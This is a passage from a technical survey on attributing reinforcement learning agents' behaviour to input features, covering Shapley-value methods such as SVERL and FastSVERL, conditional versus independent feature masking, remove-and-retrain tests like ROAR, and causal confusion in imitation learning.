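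$F$ is the set of all players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds two. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with two seats.

For an attribution, the players are features, and $v(C)$ is the agent's output when only the features in $C$ are visible. With two features, the first one's score is

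$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

Occlusion measures only the second bracket, which is the effect of hiding one feature while the other stays visible. Agent B turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance on the road sign and otherwise tosses a coin, so occlusion gave both items a score of zero. The first bracket corrects this by including the effect of revealing one item to an agent that can see neither. Revealing either item raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so each item scores 0.25.

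Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to $v(F) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Two features that always make the same difference receive the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference scores zero.
- If $v$ is a weighted sum of two other games, the scores are the same weighted sum of the scores in those games.

These four conditions determine how to divide the credit once $v$ is known, but not how to calculate $v$ when a feature is hidden. Two testers who calculate $v$ differently can therefore get different scores that both meet all four conditions.

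### Independent or conditional replacement

A trained policy expects a complete observation, so someone has to decide what it would do with part of one. Let $p^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, which is its visitation distribution without discounting. Independent replacement takes the hidden features $\bar C$ from a randomly chosen recorded state $s'$ and combines them with the visible features of the current state:

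$$v_{\text{ind}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\pi}\big[\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar C})\big].$$

Conditional replacement uses only recorded states whose visible features match the current ones:

$$v_{\text{con}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

It is also called on-manifold replacement, after the "manifold" of inputs that occur in practice.

Suppose a tester hides the ball in Breakout. Independent replacement may take a ball position from another moment of play and put the ball inside an intact wall of bricks, where it would never appear in the game. Conditional replacement considers only moments with the same bricks and the same paddle position, and averages what the agent did in them. It evaluates the network only on complete observations the agent encountered, so an exact calculation has no off-distribution inputs. According to Beechey and colleagues, researchers studying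 agents had mostly applied the SHAP software package to a policy or a value function, and SHAP treats features as independent.

A drawback of conditional replacement is that the resulting policy, written $\pi_C$ below, no longer describes what the network does when part of its input is missing. It averages the network's choices over all situations with the same visible features. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the visible features, $\pi_C$ is the closest to the original in mean squared error. An observer who had watched the agent long enough to know how often each situation arises would act this way when trying to imitate it from a partial view. The network may do much worse than this observer when a sensor fails. The scores therefore measure how much each feature reveals about the agent's action, which may differ from how much the network relies on that feature.

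### Three sets of scores for one agent

SVERL explains behaviour, outcome and prediction separately, with a different $v(C)$ for each:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s),$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[G_0 \mid s_0 = s\big],$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat V(s').$$

In the second formula, $\hat\pi$ follows $\pi_C$ in state $s$ and the original policy everywhere else. The third formula averages $\hat V$, an estimate of the return, over the states that match the visible features. It does not use $\pi_C$, and the agent's behaviour never changes.

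Beechey and colleagues show why the distinction matters in Gridworld-A, a world with two columns and three rows. The two top squares are goals. The agent starts in one of the bottom squares, loses one point per move and gains ten for reaching a goal. The features are its column $x$ and its row $y$. Moving north is always best, and is worth 8 in each bottom square and 9 in each middle square.

When the agent is in a bottom square and both coordinates are hidden, the predicted return is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, which is 8.5. Revealing $y$ lowers it to 8, whether or not $x$ is visible, so for the prediction $y$ scores −0.5 and $x$ scores zero. But the agent moves north whichever coordinates are visible. Revealing them therefore doesn't change its action or its return, and both coordinates score zero for behaviour and for outcome. Anyone who applied Shapley values to the value function and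 took the result to explain the agent's performance would wrongly conclude that $y$ harms performance.

The self-driving car shows all three sets of scores at once. Its first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The second sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map and ends the journey. Each turn costs one point and arrival earns ten. These are the scores that Beechey and colleagues obtain with conditional replacement:

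| Score of the direction and of the distance (equal in every case) | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the agent turns but contributes nothing to performance, because both routes are equally long and give a return of 8. At the second sign, a correct turn gives a return of 9 and a wrong one gives −1, so choosing at random gives 4 on average. Reading the sign adds the remaining 5 points, which the two items share. The prediction scores compare the value at each sign with the average of 8.5.

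Prediction scores can also miss a feature that decides a game. In one noughts and crosses position, the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent has to block it. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks. The prediction scores are zero for every square, because a skilled agent always draws against this opponent and the estimated return is the same in every position.

A feature can even have a negative score for the outcome. In Taxi, a standard test in which the agent collects a passenger and delivers them, knowing the destination lowers the return in one state before the pick-up, because an agent that doesn't know the passenger's location becomes more likely to head for the destination too early. It is also easy to find a convincing reason for a score after seeing it. The 2023 paper explained at length why the taxi's row contributed more than its column, but the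 2025 paper reports that the two values had been accidentally swapped. Beechey and colleagues think the explanation was not entirely wrong, but it had considered only some of the combinations of hidden features.

### Hiding features in one state or in all of them

The outcome formula above is local: it hides features in a single state. The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the agent follows $\pi_C$ everywhere:

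$$v_{\text{global}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\big[G_0 \mid s_0 = s\big], \qquad \Phi_i = \sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\phi_i(v_{\text{global}}, s).$$

Gridworld-B shows the difference. State 1 is a dead end, so the agent has to move east to state 2, then north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Half of the episodes start in state 1 and half in state 2, so the agent spends one seventh of its time in state 1 and two sevenths in each of states 2, 3 and 4.

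If both coordinates are hidden in state 1 alone, $\pi_C$ moves east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. Moving north hits a wall and loses a point, so the agent needs seven attempts on average and its return falls from 6 to 0. If only $y$ is visible, the agent could be in state 1 or in state 2, which is twice as common. It then moves east a third of the time and earns 4. Seeing $x$ is enough to earn the full 6. The scores are therefore 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. In state 2, the score of $y$ is negative because an agent that knows it is in the bottom row is more likely to move east, which is the wrong move there.

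Hiding features in a state hides them at every step the agent spends there, so a local score can include the return lost by repeating the same error many times. If a tester hid both coordinates in state 1 for a single decision and then restored them, the expected return would be about 5.1 rather than 0, because the agent would move east at the next step.

Global masking adds errors made in later states. The following values come from applying the formulas to the layout and visit frequencies in the 2025 paper:

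| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if both features or only $x$ visible | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Return if only $y$ visible | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Return if neither visible | −0.5 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 8.83 |
| Score of $x$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Score of $y$ | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Share of visits | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Weighting the scores by each state's share of visits gives 0.86 for $x$ and 0.36 for $y$, but Beechey and colleagues report 1.43 and 0.64. They probably swapped the weights of states 1 and 2 by mistake in the final average, because doing so gives exactly their figures. In both calculations, $x$ contributes more than twice as much as $y$.

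In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues drop the global version and consider averaging local scores over the states the agent visits. This cannot work for behaviour and prediction. They prove that the average is zero for every feature, because the scores measure departures from average behaviour, and these cancel. Averages of the outcome scores need not be zero, but they do not settle what those averages mean.

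### States the original agent never visits

Gridworld-B is an easy case for global masking because the masked agent never leaves the original agent's usual squares. The original agent never enters the fifth square, and the masked agent can't reach it because it only moves north or east. In a larger game, a masked agent may well reach states the original agent never visits. The performance difference lemma shows that the masked agent's loss depends on the states it reaches, but $\pi_C$ is built only from the states the original agent visits.

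The difficulty is visible in the formula for the conditional distribution, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p^\pi(s' \mid s_C) = \frac{p^\pi(s')\,\mathbf{1}[s'_C = s_C]}{\sum_{s''} p^\pi(s'')\,\mathbf{1}[s''_C = s_C]}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the visible features match and 0 otherwise. The denominator is how often the original agent meets these visible features. If it never does, the formula divides zero by zero and the masked policy is undefined.

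Local scores avoid this problem as long as the agent visits the explained state, because that state always matches itself. After leaving it, the agent follows its original policy and sees every feature. The problem can still arise under global masking, where features stay hidden in later states. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 paper addresses this, and the 2025 proofs assume that $v(C)$ is well defined for every set of features. Beechey and colleagues do handle a related complication. Averaging over other states can give some probability to an action that is unavailable in the current state, so they rescale the probabilities of the available actions.

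This gap could matter a lot in the driving game with the grass. Suppose the agent observes the bend ahead, the surface under the wheels and the speed, and a tester hides the bend throughout. Sooner or later the car runs onto the grass. The original agent never drives on grass, so no recorded state matches, and the tester has to invent a rule. If the tester restores the full view, the car steers back at once and the expected loss over 100 steps is about 1 point. If the car instead follows the agent's average behaviour on the road, it may drive straight on until the game ends and lose about 37 points. Both rules are defensible, and the importance of the bend depends on which one the tester picks.

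The formula can also mislead where it is defined. If the tester hides the surface as well, many recorded states match the visible speed. All of them are on the road, so the masked agent drives as if it were still on the road. That is reasonable for a driver who cannot tell road from grass, but most of the resulting loss again comes from driving on grass, where the original agent has no experience.

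A tester could instead average the original policy's choices over the states that the masked agent itself visits. Imitation learning uses a similar remedy, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches. When the masked agent is on grass, the average would then come from other moments on grass, where the original agent steers back. The tester would have to recalculate the averages repeatedly, because each new version of the masked policy visits different states. SVERL does not do this. A simpler precaution is to report the share of steps in a masked rollout at which the visible features have no match in ordinary play. If that share is large, the return depends heavily on the tester's fallback rule.

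Detailed observations create the opposite problem. When an observation has thousands of pixels, the visible part often identifies the exact moment of play, so only the current recorded state matches it. The masked policy is then identical to the original, and hiding the feature seems to have no effect. In Amidar, for example, the displayed score and filled segments may show how far the agent has got along a memorised route. Hiding the player's figure would then change nothing unless the tester also hid the score and segments. To apply conditional replacement to images, a tester has to accept approximate matches, group the pixels into larger features, or train a model to estimate the average.

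### Learning the masked policy

Calculating exact Shapley values requires averaging over all states for every subset of features. Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which form 65,536 subsets. Beechey and colleagues describe this as close to the feasible limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train networks to estimate the values, a method they call FastSVERL.

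One network learns the masked policy. During training, it receives states with a random set of features overwritten by a placeholder value that never occurs in the game, and it predicts the original agent's action probabilities. Several states can look identical after the overwriting, so the network cannot predict the probabilities correctly for each of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the agent's probabilities across those states, which is $\pi_C$. The placeholder causes no problem here because this network, unlike the agent, was trained on it.

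A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features in a state at once. Computing outcome scores requires another network, which estimates the return for any combination of explained state and hidden features. Without it, each combination would be a separate reinforcement learning problem.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method mainly on versions of Mastermind, in which the agent has to guess a hidden code from clues about its earlier guesses:

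| Features | States | What they could compare with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53 | Behaviour, outcome and prediction |
| 15 | More than 100,000 | Behaviour and prediction |
| 36 | At least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | Nothing |

In the smallest game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the masked policy, the masked return and the outcome scores. The typical error could still be almost 0.1, which would be large compared with a score of 0.25 like those for the road sign.

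In the largest game, training settled in all ten runs, after about 1.2 million updates for the masked policy. Smaller versions needed about as many. But stable training does not show that the values are right. Beechey and Şimşek point out that the second network may have learned only to explain the first one's approximations.

In one position from this game, the scores were highest for the three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and neutral for the first guess and the unused rows. This pattern makes the scores plausible but doesn't show that they are accurate.

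The proofs that FastSVERL can recover exact values apply only to states that the agent visits. In other states, the networks still output a number, without any indication that it is a guess. A masked rollout based on FastSVERL would therefore never fail with a division by zero, but on the grass it would rely on the network's extrapolations.

The method also depends on what the stored data cover. Beechey and Şimşek trained the masked policy on games from earlier in the agent's training. Reweighting these games to resemble the final agent's play reduced the error, but it remained higher than with fresh games. Beechey and Şimşek also expect difficulty when states vary continuously, because stored experience then contains only a sparse sample of them.

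*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies Shapley values to agents that play from images. It uses a neural network to compress each Atari observation into 16 numbers and computes a Shapley value for each number. It then trains simple copies of the agent, such as decision trees, to choose the same actions. The paper presents the conditional formula, but its algorithm specifies only SHAP for computing the scores. If SHAP works as Beechey and colleagues describe, it would treat the 16 numbers as independent. The numbers are also unlabeled, so a reader cannot tell from a high score whether the agent was responding to a ghost or a pellet.

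Training the copies does not use the Shapley values, so a copy's success is not evidence that the values are right. An agent trained on Ms. Pac-Man with A2C provides a basic check. It took the same action throughout, and its Shapley values were negligible, as they should be when no feature changes the action.

The copies again show that agreement in recorded states can differ from performance. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a decision tree chose the same action as a DQN agent in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but achieved 198.4% of the agent's return. Neither copy is a good guide to what the agent achieves. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one.

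### Credit for features the agent never uses

The main objection to conditional replacement is that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, if the model is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, seeing $x_2$ reveals the output just as well as seeing $x_1$, so conditional replacement splits the credit equally between them. Independent replacement gives all of it to $x_1$. Beechey and colleagues trace this argument for independent replacement to two 2020 papers, one by Janzing and colleagues and one by Sundararajan and Najmi.

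The car at the first road sign has the same problem. Suppose its network uses only the direction. On the car's journey, "right" always appears with 10 miles and "left" with 2 miles. Conditional replacement gives the direction and the distance attributions of 0.25 each. Independent replacement also includes the combinations "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles". The car follows the direction in both, so the direction scores 0.5 and the distance scores zero.

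A car that read only the distance would receive the same conditional scores of 0.25 each. The conditional formula for behaviour depends only on how often the agent visits each state and what it does there, so any two agents that act identically in ordinary play receive identical scores, however different their networks are. The scores can therefore be unfaithful even when calculated exactly.

Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so features that are truly ignored are rare outside contrived examples. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a feature that the network uses slightly should receive a little credit, not half of it. Their second, stronger reply is that independent replacement can produce combinations that correspond to no valid state, and the policy's output for these is hard to interpret. The car's network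 never learned how to respond to "left, 10 miles", so Hase and colleagues' objection to masked inputs applies here too.

The two positions are hard to reconcile because, when two features are correlated, only an input that breaks the correlation can show which one the network uses, and the agent has never encountered such an input. "True to the Model or True to the Data?" (Chen et al., 2020) concludes that the choice between them depends on the application. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues described problems with both kinds of replacement.

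For an agent, the right choice often depends on whether the correlation between features will last. An engineer can use conditional scores to find which sensors carry the same information in normal operation, but the scores are a poor guide to what happens when that operation changes. For the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied, the opponent's paddle was a near-perfect substitute for the ball. Conditional replacement would split the credit almost equally between the two whichever one the agent followed, so it would not have predicted that the agents would fail once the opponent became invisible. Independent replacement would create unusual frames, with the ball and the paddle at unrelated heights, but those frames would show which object the agent follows.

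Beechey and colleagues mention a variant of the Shapley value that takes causes into account. If one feature determines another, the variant credits the first. This could make the attributions worse in Pong, where the ball's position determines the opponent's. The ball would receive the credit even if the agent watched only the opponent's paddle.

Computing scores with both conditional and independent replacement can at least help identify the source of the problem. If a feature scores high with conditional replacement but close to zero with independent replacement, it carries information about the agent's action, but the network may be getting that information elsewhere.

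## Does retraining without a feature show whether the agent used it?

A retraining test makes masked inputs familiar to the model, whereas on-manifold replacement avoids unfamiliar inputs by filling in realistic values. The tester removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new model without them and measures how well it performs. If the model is an agent, the new one may find another way to do the task, so its performance may not show whether the original agent used those features.

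### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known retraining test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works as follows:

1. Draw an attribution map for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour of the dataset.
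3. Train a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution map. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared every method with a random ranking of the pixels.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the original network classified 76.68% of clean images correctly. When 90% of the pixels, chosen by the random ranking, were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Without retraining, most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

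Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features,

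$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label says whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain information about the label. All 16 share the noise $\eta$, and each has its own noise $\epsilon$. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. When the researchers removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 had gone.

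They count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find informative features. But the formula implies that the original model did use the other 12 features. A least-squares model gives them weight because they help estimate and subtract the shared noise, as a second microphone can help remove background hum from a recording. The drop without retraining occurred because the original model really depended on them. ROAR did not detect this because the new model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

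*GANMEX* (2020) also makes the general point that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than those of a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs.

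### Blurred maps score better

ROAR gives each image its own mask, and the mask's shape can reveal the image's class. For example, the retrained network can recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which removes pixels differently to reduce it.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that affects both tests. They blurred attribution maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network. In symbols, if $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde A$ for the blurred map and $X$ for the image, then

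$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The comparisons covered three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had already noticed that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of two smoother rivals.

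These counts show only the direction of the effect, and some of the differences were small. Smoothing could also have made the maps more accurate, since a raw map can be a noisy estimate of which region matters, and averaging neighbouring pixels can reduce that noise without adding information. But another result suggests that ROAR gives smooth masks better scores for their shape alone. On a collection of bird photographs, the retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither mask depended on the network. A method that removes whole objects, as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to do, should therefore also have to outperform random rectangles.

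Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. Their example has two features, each decided by a fair coin flip, and a label equal to feature 1. Suppose that one network uses feature 1, another uses feature 2, and an accurate map marks the feature each network uses. After ROAR removes the marked feature, a new model has 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second, for an average of 75%. If a fixed map that always marks feature 1 replaces both maps, the new model can only guess in either case. Average accuracy then falls to 50% and the score improves, although the fixed map contains no information about either network. The accurate map scores worse because the second network uses a feature that is useless for predicting the label, so removing it doesn't lower the new model's accuracy.

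### Training one model on random masks

It takes less compute to train a single model on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every attribution map. Because the masks are random, their shapes carry no information about the right answer.

Hase and colleagues train text classifiers on masked inputs, which they call Counterfactual Training. For each input, they add a masked copy to the training data that keeps between 5% and 50% of the words. When they removed random words from the test inputs, this training made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more robust, and the choice of filler for the missing words almost stopped mattering.

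Explanations often scored worse on classifiers that had undergone Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence. On all five datasets in their main comparison, the reduction was smaller after Counterfactual Training, by up to 24 points. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs inflate the usual scores, because an ordinary network's confidence is easier to push to an extreme. Alternatively, the training may have changed what the classifiers use. A network that is often trained on just a few random words from an input may learn to rely less on any one word.

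ROAR trains a separate model for each attribution method and removal level, while Counterfactual Training produces one model that a developer can both use and explain. The developer can therefore test the same model they use, but only if they planned for this before training.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from an existing network and fine-tune it on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their features removed. The test then never removes more than that. If a map highlights $s$ of $N$ features, the test removes a random share of them equal to

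$$\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share the tester would like to remove. With $\beta = 0.1$ and half the image highlighted, it removes at most a fifth of the highlighted pixels at a time.

To check their test, Zheng and colleagues took attribution maps they considered good and mixed in increasing amounts of noise, which gave them maps in a known order of quality. They then removed the highlighted pixels and compared the order each test produced with the known order. A correlation of −1 means that the test ranked the maps perfectly, and +1 means that it reversed them:

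| Images and type of map | Masking without retraining | ROAR | Partial removal only | Partial removal and fine-tuning (F-Fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

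Removing only part of the highlighted region accounts for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a clear difference in one row, where ROAR nearly reversed the correct order. ROAR's bias toward smooth maps can't explain this, because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, and noise makes them rougher. Zheng and colleagues blame leaks of information through the mask's shape and networks that failed to train properly.

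A tester can fine-tune the agent to earn as much reward as possible on masked observations, but the agent may then change its strategy. The tester can instead train it to copy the original agent's actions. It then learns the average action for each set of visible features, as the masked policy in FastSVERL does, and the test can credit features that the original agent ignored.

### What a retrained agent shows

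Retraining an agent without a feature shows whether the task needs that feature, but not whether the original agent used it. Removing pixels from a classifier's training images doesn't change which images it trains on, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data by acting. An agent trained without the feature may therefore visit different states and settle on a different strategy. Its return isn't distorted by unfamiliar states or observations, because it encountered both during training.

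Some Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but an agent trained from the start without a visible opponent would probably learn to follow the ball and play well. Retraining would then show that the paddle is unnecessary for playing Pong, but it would be wrong to conclude that the original agents didn't use it.

The test is more informative when the return falls. Let $\Pi_{-i}$ be the set of all policies that choose actions without using feature $i$. If the original policy $\pi$ ignores the feature, it belongs to this set, so

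$$\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{-i}} J(\pi') \ge J(\pi).$$

A well-trained agent without the feature should therefore do at least as well as the original. If it does worse, the original must have used the feature. If it does equally well, the original may or may not have used it. A policy that acts on observations with the feature masked, $\pi_m$, also belongs to $\Pi_{-i}$, so the best retrained agent can never do worse than the original agent does in a masked rollout. Comparing the two tests gives four cases:

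| Return in a masked rollout | Return after retraining | What the tester can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The original agent used the feature, if the retraining worked |
| Falls | Stays the same | Another strategy works without the feature; the original agent used it or the mask disturbed it |
| Stays the same | Falls | The retraining failed, because the masked agent shows that a good policy without the feature exists |
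| Stays the same | Stays the same | The original agent can manage without the feature, but may still use it when visible |

All of this assumes that the mask hides the feature completely. ROAR's masks, which change from image to image, would often fail to do that in a game. If a grey patch covers the car ahead in every frame of Enduro, the patch moves with the car, and a new agent can learn to steer around patches. The new agent may also reach states that the original agent never visited, where the original network's attribution map is unreliable. Removing a whole sensor, or painting over an object without leaving a trace, avoids both problems.

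### When less information helps

Retraining without a feature can also improve an agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose network learns to drive by copying a person. The car's camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network learns to brake only when the light is already on, and it drives badly. A network trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's mistake causal misidentification, but it is now usually called causal confusion.

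De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five control tasks and games, including Pong and Enduro, by adding the expert's previous action to each observation. Networks given this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored fewer points in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them. When the networks drove, the one given past positions averaged 6.5 collisions and the other averaged 3.4, though both figures varied widely.

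Causal confusion reverses ROAR's scoring when the score depends on driving performance. An accurate map of the first car would mark the brake light as very important, but removing the light and retraining produces a better driver, so the accurate map scores badly. If the tester instead measures how well the new network predicts recorded driving, the light looks useful again. A tester who retrains therefore still has to choose between measuring behaviour and measuring outcome.

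De Haan and colleagues' remedy applies random masks to agents. They train one policy

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\ G]\big),$$

where $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that says which features are visible. The network receives $G$ as an input too, so it knows what is missing. They then let the policy play with different masks and fit a linear formula that predicts how well each mask does from the features it leaves visible. Each feature's weight in this formula works as an attribution for the outcome, and a feature that misleads the policy gets a negative weight.

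After tens of episodes, the method found the correct features in two simple control tasks. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the method kept the numbers describing the ball and paddles and dropped those describing the previous action. Training on random masks was not enough by itself, since a policy trained this way improved on the confused policy in only one of the three Atari games when it played with every feature visible.

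This method makes the masks familiar but doesn't prevent state shift, because the policy learns only from the expert's recordings and a poor mask may lead it into states the expert never visited. A tester could train a reinforcement learning agent in a similar way by choosing a random mask for each episode, so that the agent also trains in the states each mask leads to. The mask would have to stay the same for the whole episode, or an agent with memory could use features it observed before they were masked.

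Causal confusion remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including general-purpose robots that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It notes that each case has needed its own fix or costly access to an expert during training. It also mentions a dissenting view that these failures come from a shift in which states the agent visits, caused by feedback from its own actions. The two explanations overlap, since the brake light is a reliable cue for braking in the recordings and becomes unreliable only once the network controls the brake.

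Reinforcement learning should prevent the simplest version of the problem, because an agent that never starts braking crashes during training and loses reward. But agents trained with reinforcement learning can still learn patterns that hold only in their training levels. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Limiting how much of the observation could influence each action improved the agents' returns on new levels. A retraining test should therefore measure performance on both training levels and new levels, since a feature may help on one set and hurt on the other.

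### Robots with fewer sensors

No published work appears to use ROAR to compare attribution maps for reinforcement learning agents. The closest experiment is in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), where Yu, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot, bound and get up after a fall. They ranked the robot's nine types of sensor reading with integrated gradients and found that four accounted for about 80% of the total importance: joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity. They then trained new policies on some or all of these four, depending on the skill, and others on only the five lower-ranked types.

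Policies with only the top-ranked readings achieved 94% to 99% of the original performance. This is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems. Hooker and colleagues found that a version of ROAR that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest hardly distinguished good maps from bad ones. Yu and colleagues also started these policies from selected body positions during training, while the policies with all readings started from random ones.

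The policies with only low-ranked readings are more informative. They reached 12% of the original forward speed when trotting and 6% when bounding. But one such policy got up after a fall about as well as the original, although far fewer training runs succeeded. The original relied heavily on joint positions, but the position of each foot depends on the joint angles, so the new policy could probably get much of the same information from the foot positions. The attribution may therefore be correct about the original policy even though the task doesn't strictly need the readings it ranked highest. The study did not train policies on randomly chosen readings, so it can't show how much better the ranking is than chance.

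Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, trained a simulated two-legged robot without some of its 348 readings. They were testing a new network component that combines several past observations, not an attribution. The table gives average returns over the last quarter of training:

| Readings removed | After 1 million training steps | After 3 million |
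|---|---|---|
| None (standard agent) | 4,092 | Not reported |
| Velocity | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Mass and inertia | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Force | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Velocity, mass and inertia | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocity and force | 1,382 | 1,309 |
| Mass, inertia and force | 4,537 | 5,176 |

The improvement may come from the new component, which the standard agent lacked, so it doesn't show that force readings harm the robot's performance. The component also makes velocity readings less necessary, because it lets an agent estimate velocity by comparing successive positions. Wang and Chen never removed the position readings because they expected learning to fail without them.

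The results depend on which features the tester removes together. Removing velocity or force alone lowered the return little or not at all, but removing both cut it by about two thirds. A tester who removes one feature at a time would miss this combined effect, just as occlusion misses the two interchangeable items on the road sign.

Whether mass and inertia readings seem essential or unnecessary after retraining also depends on the learning method. After 1 million steps without them, agents with the new component had a return of 4,248, while agents with either of two existing kinds of memory had a return of about 530. Training time matters too. When velocity was also removed, the return tripled between 1 and 3 million steps. A low return after retraining may therefore only mean that the new agent needed more time or a better learning method.

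### Cost and variation between runs

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods at five removal levels and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 in total. Wang and Chen took about 48 hours to train a humanoid robot once, for 3 million steps. Repeating that run 450 times would take nearly two and a half years on one machine.

Five runs per setting would probably be too few. On ImageNet, the five retrained networks had nearly the same accuracy (63.53% ± 0.13). For the humanoid without velocity, mass and inertia, the return after 3 million steps was 2,978 ± 1,311. If 1,311 is the standard deviation between runs, a tester would need nearly 80 runs, or about five months of computing, to reduce the standard error to 5% of the average for one setting.

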